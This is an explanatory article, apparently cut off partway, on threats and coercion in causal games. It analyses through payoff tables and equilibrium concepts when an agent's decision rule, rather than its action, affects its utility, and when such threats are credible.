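# Coercion by threat in causal games: when an agent's decision rule affects its utility but its decision does not

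## What is a causal game, and how does a decision differ from a decision rule?

Coercion by threat is the attempt to change what another agent does by making harm depend on its choice. A blackmailer who demands money for silence usually gains nothing from publishing the secret. The blackmailer gains when the victim pays, and the victim pays because of what the blackmailer would do after a refusal. A theory of threats therefore has to distinguish publishing the secret from planning to publish it if the victim refuses, because the two affect the blackmailer very differently.

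A causal game is a directed graph of variables belonging to several agents, in which arrows represent causal influence or available information. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used such graphs to look for an experimental way to tell which parts of a system are agents. In one of their examples, a two-agent game, an agent's action cannot affect its own payoff, but the rule that selects the action can. They left open which agents would learn to use that influence.

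Causal games grew out of influence diagrams, which are graphs for the decisions of a single agent. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extended them to several agents, mainly to write games down compactly and solve them faster. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) added a notion of subgames. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) required the arrows to stand for causes, so that one can ask what would happen if somebody changed the game from outside. The name "causal game" comes from this requirement.

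### Variables, arrows and rules

The variables come in three kinds. A chance variable gets its value from a natural process, a decision variable takes the value its owner chooses, and a utility variable is a number its owner wants to be large. An arrow into a chance or utility variable represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision variable means that the owner knows the value of the variable where the arrow starts when choosing.

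Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and makes a decision D to go right (D = 1) or left (D = 0). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is a chain, D → X → U.

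A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. Here X and U are both descendants of D, so the mouse's choice can affect where it ends up and whether it eats.

Going right gets the cheese in two ways. Either the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese happens to be on the left. The total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For going left the same sum gives 0.30. In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is the better choice when p and q are both above one half, and also when both are below it. (In the second case the ice usually throws the mouse the wrong way and the cheese is usually on the left, so a mouse that wants to land on the left should aim right.)

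No arrow enters D, because the mouse learns nothing before it moves. If it could smell which side the cheese was on, the graph would need a variable for the smell, with an information arrow into D. A decision is the action taken on one occasion, such as "go left", while a decision rule is a function from what the agent observes to what it does, such as "go towards the smell". When the smell comes from the left, the rules "always go left" and "go towards the smell" produce the same decision, so someone who watched only those occasions could not tell which rule the mouse was using. A rule may also be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action for each possible observation.

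### Mechanism variables

The graph so far does not show how agents arrive at their rules. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. A tilde marks the mechanism. For the mouse, X̃ is the slip probability, Ũ is the probability that the cheese is on a given side, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable, and the enlarged graph is called a mechanised graph.

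An arrow from one mechanism to another means that some change to the first, with every other mechanism held fixed, changes the second. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse finds out, then going left becomes the better choice by 0.70 to 0.30 and the mouse's rule changes, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. There is also an arrow X̃ → D̃, since ice that usually reversed the mouse's steps would change its best choice too. A smaller change in the cheese's probability, say from 0.9 to 0.6, would not change the rule, but the arrow requires only that some change would.

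Arrows between mechanisms can point against the order of events. The mouse decides before it finds the cheese, but the cheese's mechanism influences the mouse's decision rule because the mouse considers the likely outcome when it chooses. Arrows between mechanisms can also form loops, unlike arrows between ordinary variables. For example, two agents' decision rules can each depend on the other's, and such a loop may have several solutions or none.

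Kenton and colleagues explain the difference between mechanisms and ordinary variables in terms of repeated play. An experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse in the same grid, and the mouse adapts its rule to what happened in earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism holds in every round, so the mouse can learn about it. A change to an ordinary variable happens in a single round after learning has settled, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter observes many rounds after learning has settled.

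### Changing a decision and changing a rule

The distinction has much larger consequences when a second agent is watching than it does with one mouse. The standard example is a job market that Hammond and colleagues take from economics. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. The firm sees whether the worker went, but not whether the worker is hard-working, and decides whether to offer a job. A job raises the worker's utility by 5, and going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

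Suppose that the worker never goes to university, and that the firm hires applicants without a degree and rejects those with one. Neither side can do better given what the other does. The worker gets the job without giving up any utility. The firm gets an average utility of 0.5 by hiring applicants without degrees, compared with −0.5 by rejecting them. Its policy of rejecting graduates doesn't lower its utility because no graduates apply.

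If one worker is forced to attend university after both sides have settled on their rules, the firm's rule stays the same, so the worker pays for the degree, isn't hired, and ends up with −1.5 on average. If attending university is instead the worker's fixed rule, and the firm knows this before it chooses its own, a degree carries no information. Half of all graduates are then hard-working, so the firm does best to hire them, and the worker ends up with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The worker attends university in both cases, so the difference of 5 comes entirely from the firm's response to the rule.

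Hammond and colleagues use "policy" to mean an agent's collection of decision rules, and they call the first kind of change a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. In the mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention acts on the decision variable. A pre-policy intervention acts on that variable's mechanism, and its effects can travel along the arrows to other agents' rules. The two interventions differ in the information that agents have when they choose their rules. The order of moves within the game is the same in both.

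Forcing a decision also differs from observing one. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) give a deterrence example in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*. A state's forces are equally likely to be strong or weak. The state sends an explicit warning only when they are strong, and its adversary attacks only when they are weak. Given that the state has sent an explicit warning, its expected utility is 1, because the warning is a sign of strength. If allies force it to send the explicit warning every time, its expected utility drops to 0, because half the time its forces are weak and the adversary attacks anyway.

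*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to changes to a decision rule that only some agents can see. It also uses the framework to model commitment, where an agent fixes its rule before the others choose theirs. In the paper's example, one of the first player's two actions is better for it whatever the second player does, and the first player gets a utility of 2 in ordinary play. If it visibly commits to the worse action, the second player's best reply changes and the first player gets 3.

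### Best responses and equilibria

To say what agents will do, one needs an assumption about how they choose their rules. Write π for a full set of decision rules, one for each decision in the game. Write π_a for the part that belongs to agent a, and π_−a for everybody else's. If each agent decides only once, π_a is a single rule. Once all the rules are in place, every variable in the game has a definite probability distribution, and agent a's expected utility is the average of its utility U_a over that distribution:

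EU_a(π) = Σ_u u · Pr(U_a = u | π)

A best response is a rule, or set of rules, that gives an agent the highest expected utility it can get while the other agents' rules stay the same. That is, π_a is a best response to π_−a if

EU_a(π_a, π_−a) ≥ EU_a(π′_a, π_−a) for every alternative π′_a.

The second half of each bracket stays the same. An agent looking for a best response compares its own options while holding its opponents' rules fixed, and ignores that they might choose different rules if it did.

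A Nash equilibrium is a set of rules in which every agent plays a best response to the rest:

π_a ∈ argmax over π′_a of EU_a(π′_a, π_−a), for every agent a.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the worker skips university and the firm rejects graduates. It has others, including one in which the worker always attends and the firm hires every graduate. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a causal game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. For example, a worker who is forced to attend gets −1.5 if the firm's rule is to reject graduates and 3.5 if its rule is to hire them.

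Nash equilibrium is a weak requirement in games where one agent sees what another has done. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two warehouse robots. Robot one moves quickly or slowly, and moving quickly breaks something one time in three. Robot two sees how robot one moves, then decides whether to patrol for breakages and repair them. It gets 6 if nothing is left broken and loses 1 if it patrols. After a quick move it should patrol, because patrolling gives it 5 and staying put gives it 4 on average. After a slow move there is nothing to repair, so patrolling gives it 5 and staying put gives it 6. But there is a Nash equilibrium in which robot one moves quickly and robot two's rule is to patrol in either case. The rule is suboptimal only after a slow move, which never happens in this equilibrium, so it doesn't lower robot two's expected utility.

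Subgame perfect equilibrium closes this gap. A subgame is a part of the game that one can solve separately, with the values of the variables outside it fixed, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of rules that forms a Nash equilibrium in every one of them:

π restricted to G′ is in NE(G′), for every subgame G′ of the game G,

where NE(G′) is the set of Nash equilibria of G′. (Strictly, only subgames that some set of rules could actually reach count.) The situation after a slow move is a subgame, robot two's best response there is to stay put, and the rule "always patrol" fails. Game theorists say that the definition removes non-credible threats, meaning choices that an agent would have no interest in carrying out if the moment came. If each agent decides only once, at least one subgame perfect equilibrium always exists, provided that agents may randomise.

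### A graphical test for what matters to a rule

Finding which mechanisms an agent's best decision rule depends on could require solving the game repeatedly with different parameters. Koller and Milch found a test, called s-reachability (for strategic relevance), that needs only the graph. They stated it for the rules of other decisions, and later work extended it to the mechanisms of all variables.

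To find out whether the mechanism of a variable Y matters to the rule at a decision D, add a new variable Ŷ to the graph with a single arrow, into Y. Then take the utilities of D's owner that are descendants of D, and call them U_D. The mechanism matters if Ŷ is connected to U_D given D and everything the agent observes at D:

Y is s-reachable from D if and only if Ŷ and U_D are d-connected given D and the parents of D.

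Two variables are d-connected if there is an open path between them. The arrows along the path can point in either direction. A known variable in the middle of a path closes it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. If two of the path's arrows point into the same variable, the path is closed there unless that variable or one of its descendants is known.

To test whether the slip probability matters to the mouse, we add the new variable X̂ with an arrow into X, which gives the path X̂ → X → U. The mouse observes nothing, so the only known variable is D. The path is open because X is unknown and no arrows along it meet head to head. The mechanised graph therefore gets the arrow X̃ → D̃, which we already justified by calculation.

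In the job market example, the test also shows that the firm's payoffs don't matter to the worker's rule, because every path from them to the worker's utility is closed. A firm with different payoffs would hire different people, but the test holds all other mechanisms fixed, including the firm's hiring rule. If the worker already knows the hiring rule, also knowing the firm's payoffs doesn't help the worker choose a rule.

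Koller and Milch proved the test sound and complete. If it finds no connection, then no choice of numbers for that graph can make the mechanism matter, and if it finds one, some choice of numbers does. The result applies to agents who act sensibly in every situation, including those that never arise, as subgame perfection requires. Agents who only play best responses may do anything in situations of probability zero, so whatever determines which situations arise can matter to them too. Hammond and colleagues give a slightly wider test for that case. The proportion of lazy workers matters to the worker's rule under this wider test but not under s-reachability, where a worker who knows their own temperament can ignore how common it is.

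Both tests use only utilities that are descendants of the decision. If an agent has no such utilities, as in the game that Kenton and colleagues left open, U_D is empty, so s-reachability puts no arrow into that agent's decision rule.

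## How can a decision rule affect a utility that the decision cannot?

The game that Kenton and colleagues left open has two agents, A and B, who make one decision each. The letters also stand for the decisions, and the agents' utilities are U_A and U_B. Each agent's decision affects the other's utility. B's decision also affects B's own utility, but A's decision has no effect on A's own. The graph has these arrows:

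A → U_B, B → U_B, B → U_A

No sequence of arrows leads from A to U_A, so U_A is a non-descendant utility, meaning that its owner's decision cannot causally affect it. A's payoff depends on what B does.

B must choose without seeing A's action. If B could see it, the graph would have an information arrow A → B, and the path A → B → U_A would make U_A a descendant of A. An information arrow B → A creates no such path, so A can know what B has chosen and still be unable to affect U_A.

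A's decision rule, Ã, is a different matter. As Kenton and colleagues point out, U_A is a descendant of Ã along this path in the mechanised graph:

Ã → B̃ → B → U_A

A's rule influences B's rule, B's rule selects B's action, and B's action affects A's utility. A's own action isn't on the path.

### What each link requires

B's decision rule can respond to A's, as the arrow Ã → B̃ requires, only if B cares what A does and learns how A behaves before choosing its own rule.

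The s-reachability test confirms that A's rule can matter to B. If we add a variable Â with an arrow into A, the path Â → A → U_B is open, because B doesn't know A's action when it chooses. No arrow runs from B̃ to Ã, so the dependence goes one way. We can therefore find A's utility under a given rule by fixing the rule, working out B's best response, and calculating A's utility from that response.

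The test gives no arrow from A's payoffs to B's rule, for the same reason the firm's payoffs didn't matter to the worker's rule. B's own payoffs do matter, because A's rule influences B's choice only if it changes which of B's options is best. If A harms B whatever B does, B is worse off but may have no reason to choose differently.

B also needs a way to learn A's rule. If the game is played repeatedly, B can learn the rule from earlier rounds, but it has to try each of its options at least occasionally, since otherwise it won't see how A reacts to them. Alternatively, A can commit to a rule where B can see it. In the commitment example from Mishra and colleagues, the first player gains only if the second player sees the commitment. If the second player doesn't see it, it keeps its old reply, and the first player gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get in ordinary play. (The paper's text gives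 2 for the hidden commitment, but its payoff table gives 1.)

An outsider can break the link B̃ → B by forcing B's choice on one occasion. A's rule then makes no difference to U_A on that occasion.

The arrow B → U_A requires that B's decision affects A's utility. If it doesn't, A's rule may still change what B does, but that change won't affect A's utility.

Ã has no effect on U_A if B's rule can't change. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar dependence in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. If the same actions start leading to different states, the critic revises its predictions and the actor then behaves differently. If the critic's predictions stay the same, so does the actor's behaviour. The way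 actions lead to states therefore influences the actor's rule only through the critic's, much as A's rule influences U_A only through B's.

### The payment example

Kenton and colleagues give the graph without payoffs and don't describe the game as a threat. The payment example uses one possible set of payoffs, chosen to show how a threat fits the graph.

B first decides whether to pay A. A sees what B has done, so there is an information arrow B → A, and then decides whether to harm B. B loses 2 if it pays and 5 if A harms it. A gains 3 if B pays, whatever A does afterwards. Harming B does not affect A's utility.

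A has two possible actions in each of two situations, which makes four deterministic rules.

| A's rule | B's utility if it pays | B's utility if it refuses | B's best reply | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | −2 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| Always harm | −7 | −5 | Refuse | 0 |
| Harm only after refusal | −2 | −5 | Pay | 3 |
| Harm only after payment | −7 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |

B pays only if A's rule is to harm it after a refusal but not after a payment. B then loses 2 by paying instead of 5 by refusing. Under the rule "always harm", B doesn't pay because paying wouldn't protect it, so A gets nothing and B ends up with −5, worse than the −2 it gets under the threat.

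Now suppose that B's rule stays the same whatever rule A adopts. B observes nothing before it chooses, so its rule is simply a probability r of paying. A's expected utility is then

EU_A = 3r

under all four of A's rules. If B is certain to pay, A gets 3 in every row of the table, and if B is certain to refuse, A gets 0 in every row. All four rules are therefore best responses for A, whatever B's rule is.

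The last column of the table comes from a different calculation, in which B's rule is free to change. Write π_A for A's rule and BR_B(π_A) for B's best response to it. The column lists

EU_A(π_A, BR_B(π_A)).

A's rule appears twice in this expression. The first appearance doesn't change the result, because A's actions don't affect U_A. The rule changes the result only through its second appearance, inside B's response.

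Game theorists use the same calculation for Stackelberg games, in which one agent, the leader, commits to a strategy that the others observe before choosing theirs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the leader looks for the strategy with the highest payoff when the follower plays its best response. In the payment example, A is the leader and B the follower, even though B acts first, because A's rule has to be in place before B chooses.

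Changing A's rule can lower A's utility here, even though changing its action alone does not. Suppose A harms B only if B refuses to pay, and B has decided to pay. If someone forces A to harm B on one occasion, B's utility falls from −2 to −7 and A still gets 3. If someone instead changes A's rule to "never harm", and B finds out, B stops paying and A's utility falls from 3 to 0. A doesn't harm B before or after the change of rule, so its loss comes from a change in what it would have done after a refusal.

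When the threat works, B pays and A never has to carry it out. An onlooker who saw only these rounds couldn't tell whether A's rule was "harm only after refusal" or "never harm". To tell them apart, someone would have to make B refuse and watch what A did.

None of this explains why A would adopt the threatening rule. If A treats B's rule as fixed, it has four equally good rules and no reason to prefer the one that gets it paid. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents give best responses in every situation and choose between equally good rules by a fixed order of preference. Under these assumptions, A might adopt the threatening rule, but only because it happened to come first in that order. They acknowledge that their assumptions exclude agents who exploit the path from Ã to U_A, and they ask which agents would learn to do so. Their algorithm for finding agents also misclassifies A's decision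 in this game as a chance variable. Another question is whether B should believe that A would harm it after a refusal, when A would have nothing to gain.

### Harming B some of the time

A can also randomise. Let p be the probability that A harms B after a refusal, and q the probability that A harms B after a payment. The four rules in the table are the cases where p and q are each 0 or 1. B's expected utilities are

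paying: −2 − 5q
refusing: −5p

so B pays when −2 − 5q is greater than −5p, or equivalently when

5(p − q) > 2.

The left-hand side is the expected harm B avoids by paying, and the right-hand side is the price. B pays if paying lowers its chance of harm by more than 0.4.

So A doesn't have to punish every refusal to make B pay. With p = 0.5 and q = 0, B gets −2.5 on average by refusing and −2 by paying, so it pays. But frequent harm may not be enough to make B pay. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, A harms B most of the time whether or not it pays, but B gets −4.5 on average by refusing and −5 by paying, so it refuses.

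More generally, if paying lowers B's utility by c and harm lowers it by h, then B pays when h(p − q) > c. Since p − q can't be more than 1, A can't extract a payment that lowers B's utility more than the harm would. The condition doesn't depend on how much A gains.

A's utility is 0 when p − q is below 0.4 and 3 when it is above, so most small changes to A's rule have no effect on A's utility. A rule with p and q each picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has an 18% chance of making B pay. At exactly 0.4, B is indifferent. A common convention, which defines a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is that an indifferent follower does whatever the leader prefers.

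### Influence without a threat

A's threat depends on the information arrow B → A. Without it, A couldn't see whether B had paid, so it would have to harm B with the same probability in both cases. Then p = q, the left-hand side of the condition is 0, and B refuses to pay regardless of A's rule.

A's rule can influence B without that arrow if B's payoff depends on how the two agents' actions combine. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. B gets 2 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. A gets 3 if B chooses 1, whatever A chooses.

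For example, A might lead a band that plays every night in either town 0 or town 1, and B might be a fan who has to set off before hearing which. A also owns a bar in town 1 and earns 3 whenever B goes there. If A plays in town 1 with probability s, B expects 2s from going to town 1 and 2(1 − s) from going to town 0, so B goes to town 1 when s is above one half. A therefore gets 3 if it usually plays in town 1 and 0 if it usually plays in town 0.

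A's choice of venue on a single night doesn't affect its earnings. If A has to play in town 0 one night, after years in town 1, B still turns up in town 1 and A still gets 3, while B misses the concert. If A moves to town 0 for good, B learns to go there instead and A's earnings stop. The influence runs along Ã → B̃ → B → U_A, as in the payment example.

But A isn't threatening B. A's action can't depend on what B does, so A can't punish B for going to the wrong town. When both are in town 1, B gets 2, the most it can get in this game. In the threat game, B gets −2 when it pays under threat, compared with 0 if A never harmed anyone. Both games have the same path in their mechanised graphs, so we can't conclude from the path alone that A is coercing B.

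### When A's action also affects its own utility

An agent can gain from its rule's effect on others even when its actions also affect its utility directly, in which case its utility reflects both effects. In the commitment example from Mishra and colleagues, the first player's worse action gives it 1 less utility than its better one, whatever the second player does. When the second player sees the commitment and changes its reply, the first player gains 2. The commitment therefore raises the first player's utility by 1, from 2 to 3.

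The first player can do even better by randomising. It needs to choose the worse action only one time in three to keep the second player's new reply in place. (At exactly one in three the second player is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that it does what the first player prefers.) The first player then gets about 3.67, because it takes the direct loss less often. In the payment example, A has no such loss to reduce, and any rule with p − q above 0.4 gets it 3.

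Prediction can have the same mixture of effects. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy for making predictions and a follower responds by intervening on some of the variables involved. The paper also describes earlier work in which the follower is an individual who changes their own characteristics to get a more favourable prediction. As in the payment example, the leader commits to a rule first and acts last, because it makes the prediction after the individual has made the changes. But if the leader wants to predict accurately, its utility depends directly on each prediction as well as on how people respond to the policy.

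Separating the two effects in games like these requires comparing how a change in A's decision rule affects U_A when B's rule stays the same with how it affects U_A when B can respond. If U_A isn't a descendant of A, the change has no effect when B's rule stays the same, whatever the payoffs are. Any effect of A's rule on U_A must then come from B's response.

This structure also cannot occur in a zero-sum game, where one agent's loss is the other's equal gain. If A could harm B, A would benefit directly, and U_A would be a descendant of A. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a leader in a zero-sum game gets only its maximin value, the most it could guarantee itself against any opponent, so it gains nothing by committing first. In the payment example, the agents' interests partly coincide. Both prefer a payment without harm to a refusal followed by harm, and A's threat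 works by making B choose between those two outcomes.

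## When is such a threat credible?

B should pay only if it expects A to harm it after a refusal. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what A would want to do at that point. In the payment example, A would have nothing to gain or lose by carrying out the threat, whereas with most real threats the threatener would lose something.

### Why every rule is a best response for A

Koller and Milch showed how to find the best rule for a decision D when all the other rules are fixed. For each situation that the agent might observe, written pa_D, it chooses the probability π(d) of each action d so as to maximise

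Σ_d π(d) Σ_u u · Pr(u | d, pa_D).

The inner sum is the utility the agent expects from action d, including only the agent's utilities that are descendants of D. Leaving out the others doesn't change which action is best as long as everybody else's decision rules stay fixed. For example, U_A is 0 after a refusal and 3 after a payment, whether or not A harms B, so including it would add the same number to both of A's options.

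But U_A is A's only utility. Without it the inner sum has no terms, so the expression is 0 for every rule, and every rule maximises it.

Later work, such as *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), keeps the restriction. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates Koller and Milch's definition of reliance, under which decision D relies on decision D′ if changing the rule at D′ can make some optimal rule at D stop being optimal. All of A's rules are always optimal, so no change in B's rule can have this effect. A therefore doesn't rely on B's decision, even though that decision alone determines A's utility.

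Hammond and colleagues limit their wider relevance test to decisions with at least one descendant utility, and this game shows why they need that restriction. The test also counts whatever affects the situations an agent observes, and A observes B's decision. Without the restriction, the test would wrongly add an arrow from B's rule to A's rule.

### The threat as a subgame perfect equilibrium

Because of the tie, each of A's four rules forms a Nash equilibrium with B's best reply to it. B's best reply is to pay if A's rule is the threat and to refuse if it is any of the other three.

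All four equilibria are also subgame perfect. The game has two smaller subgames, one that starts after B pays and one that starts after B refuses. In each of them, only A still has a choice, and both actions give it the same utility, so any choice is optimal. Subgame perfection excludes a threat only if the agent would do better by not carrying it out. Here A would do equally well, so subgame perfection excludes neither the threat nor the three equilibria in which A gets nothing.

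Trembling hand perfection, a stricter requirement, doesn't separate them either. It requires that the agents' rules still make sense when everybody makes mistakes with some tiny probability. Hammond and colleagues show with their warehouse robots that this can exclude a subgame perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium, robot one moves slowly, and robot two patrols only after a quick move. Robot one expects 2 from either speed, but if robot two occasionally errs, moving quickly becomes better. B's mistakes can't break A's tie like this, because if B sometimes refuses by accident, A loses the same amount under all four rules. If A itself errs with a small probability ε, it harms B with probability 1 − ε after a refusal and ε after a payment. The difference is still far above the 0.4 that makes B pay.

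Which equilibrium results therefore depends on how A chooses between equally good rules. Kenton and colleagues assume a fixed order of preference, so that agents don't switch rules after a change that doesn't affect which rules are best. Under that assumption, A may happen to have a rule that threatens B, but it can't choose that rule in order to get paid. Suppose B's payment started going to somebody else, or paying started to cost B 6, so that B would rather accept the harm. If A made threats in order to get paid, it would no longer have a reason to make this one. But under the fixed order, A keeps whatever rule it had, because its rules tied before the change and still tie after it.

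Some other natural ways of breaking ties don't produce the threat. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies agents who commit one after another, and assumes that an indifferent agent does what is best for the agent just before it. An A that broke ties this way would never harm B, and a spiteful A would always harm B, so B would refuse in both cases. B pays only if A breaks the tie against B after a refusal and in B's favour after a payment.

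### A small cost or a small gain

A's indifference also disappears if its decision has even a small effect on its utility. For example, if harming B changes A's utility by 0.1, the graph has an arrow A → U_A, and A has a reason to prefer one action to the other.

If harming B lowers A's utility by 0.1, A's threat to harm B isn't credible. After a refusal, A gets −0.1 by harming B and 0 by leaving it alone. After a payment, A gets 2.9 by harming B and 3 by leaving it alone. So A never harms B. B can work this out, expects to lose 2 by paying and nothing by refusing, and refuses. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, backward induction. The threat fails if harming B causes any loss to A, even one of 0.001.

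The threat is still part of a Nash equilibrium. If B pays, A never has to carry out the threat, so the threatening rule gives A a utility of 3, and A can't do better. Paying is B's best response to that rule. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out equilibria like this one, which depend on an agent's planned behaviour in a situation that never arises, even though the agent would behave differently if it did.

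If A instead gains 0.1 from harming B, it does so whether or not B has paid, so B refuses.

| Effect of harming B on A's utility | A's rule | B's reply | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never harm | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Any of the four | Depends on A's rule | 0 or 3 | −5, −2 or 0 |
| +0.1 | Always harm | Refuse | 0.1 | −5 |

Liking to harm B whether or not B pays makes A worse at extortion, because paying wouldn't protect B. For the threat to be credible without any commitment, A must prefer to harm B after a refusal but not after a payment. If harming B raised A's utility by 0.1 after a refusal and lowered it by 0.1 after a payment, "harm only after refusal" would be A's one best rule, and B would pay. A person who gets angry at refusals and would feel guilty about hurting someone who had paid has such preferences.

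### Threats that survive in a game tree

Subgame perfection excludes a costly threat only if the moment for carrying it out belongs to a subgame, which depends partly on how one draws the game. People usually draw a game as a tree that branches at every chance event and every decision. Part of a tree counts as a subgame only if the agents who act in it can tell that they are in that part. Hammond and colleagues found that a causal game often has more subgames than the corresponding tree, so subgame perfection rules out more non-credible threats in the causal game.

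In a modified version of the job market example, the firm cares only about whether a worker has a degree. The game tree splits at the start on the worker's temperament, which the firm still can't see, so it has no subgame smaller than the whole. But in the causal graph, temperament affects the firm's utility only through the worker's decision whether to study, which the firm does see, so one can solve the firm's decision separately.

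A blackmailer could benefit from the same gap. Suppose that A threatens to harm B unless B pays. B is either rich or poor, and paying hurts B more if B is poor, but B would rather pay than be harmed in either case. A sees whether B pays but not whether B is rich, and harming B lowers A's utility by 0.1. In the game tree, A can't tell a rich B's refusal from a poor B's, so no subgame begins after a refusal, and the threat passes the test even though A would lose by carrying it out. In the causal game, B's wealth doesn't affect A's utility once A has seen what B did, so A's decision is a subgame and the threat fails the test.

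Rules that are subgame perfect in the causal game are also subgame perfect in the tree, but the reverse may not hold. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, makes the same comparison and adds that working through the subgames of the causal game can, in the best case, find a Nash equilibrium exponentially faster. The causal game can rule out threats that subgame perfection in the tree allows, but some other tests on the tree can rule them out too. Trembling hand perfection also removes the threat that A loses utility by carrying out, because if both kinds of B occasionally refused, A would keep incurring that loss. In the original payment example, the tree already has both subgames, so the causal game does not help break A's tie.

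### Commitment

A can make a threat credible, even one it would lose by carrying out, if it irreversibly fixes its rule before B chooses. The economist Thomas Schelling built his account of threats on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling's threatener announces that it will respond to defiance with something it would prefer not to do when the time came, so it has to bind itself, and it gains by giving up some of its freedom to choose. Suppose that harming B would lower A's utility by 100. If A has bound itself to harm B after a refusal, and B knows this, B pays and A gets 3 without losing the 100.

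In a causal game, commitment is an intervention on a decision rule. Mishra and colleagues represent it by setting the leader's mechanism variable to the chosen rule and removing the arrows that enter it. The leader's rule then stops responding to the rest of the game, while the follower's rule still responds to the leader's. Their example has these payoffs, with the leader's utility first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
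|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the outcome is top and left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 from left and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 from right, so it plays right. The leader then expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

This leader has a single best rule, and the commitment overrides it. In the payment example, no arrows enter Ã, so the intervention only settles a tie. Once harming B lowers A's utility, arrows do enter Ã, and A's commitment has to override what A would prefer after B refuses.

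The idea of leadership goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Sauerberg and Oesterheld recount his argument that a firm gains if it can commit to a level of production before its rival responds. They also point out that, if an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to the strategy it plays there. This guarantee does not hold for a leader who can commit only to a single action. *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010), by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, works out the range of payoffs a leader can get in two-player games and compares it with the payoffs from simultaneous play and from following.

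In the payment example, A's best Nash equilibrium already gives it 3, and no rule can get it more. With commitment, A no longer has to rely on B expecting that equilibrium. This advantage depends on A being the one who commits, and it could disappear if B bound itself to refuse before A chose, or if each agent's rule could depend on the other's.

Randomising helps a leader only if the follower sees the probabilities and not the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that a follower sometimes knows only a leader's long-run habits and sometimes sees the action itself. If the follower in the coin-toss example saw how the coin had landed, it would play left after top and right after bottom, and the leader would average 2.5 instead of 3.5. In the payment example, B always pays if it knows only that A punishes half of all refusals. If A tossed a coin beforehand and B learned the result, B would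 pay only half the time, and A would average 1.5.

Schelling also saw a use for threats that the threatener carries out only some of the time, because the threatener then loses less on average if something goes wrong. Suppose again that A loses 100 by harming B, and that B intends to pay but fails 5% of the time. If A punishes every failure, it averages 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15, which is worse than leaving B alone. If A punishes half of them, it averages 2.85 − 2.5 = 0.35, and B still has enough reason to pay.

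John Nash built commitment into a theory of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each player first chooses a threat, the strategy it must use if the two fail to agree. The players learn each other's threats and then bargain. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains, measured from the outcome in which both carry out their threats.

In the payment example, suppose A threatens to harm B and B threatens to refuse to pay. If they fail to agree, A gets 0 and B gets −5. If they instead agree that B will pay with probability r and A will do no harm, A gains 3r and B gains 5 − 2r relative to not agreeing. The product 3r(5 − 2r) rises as r goes from 0 to 1, so the solution is that B pays for certain, which leaves A with 3 and B with −2. If A could make no threat, both would get 0 without an agreement, and B would reject any agreement to pay.

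Nash recognised that players would not usually want to carry out their threats, and assumed something like an umpire who makes them do it. His theory therefore covers which threats are worth making when players are bound to carry them out. Schelling took up the problem of how players might bind themselves without an umpire.

### How the target learns the rule

A can make its rule known by building a reputation, which it does by punishing refusals where later targets can see. Each punishment lowers A's utility now but leads later targets to pay.

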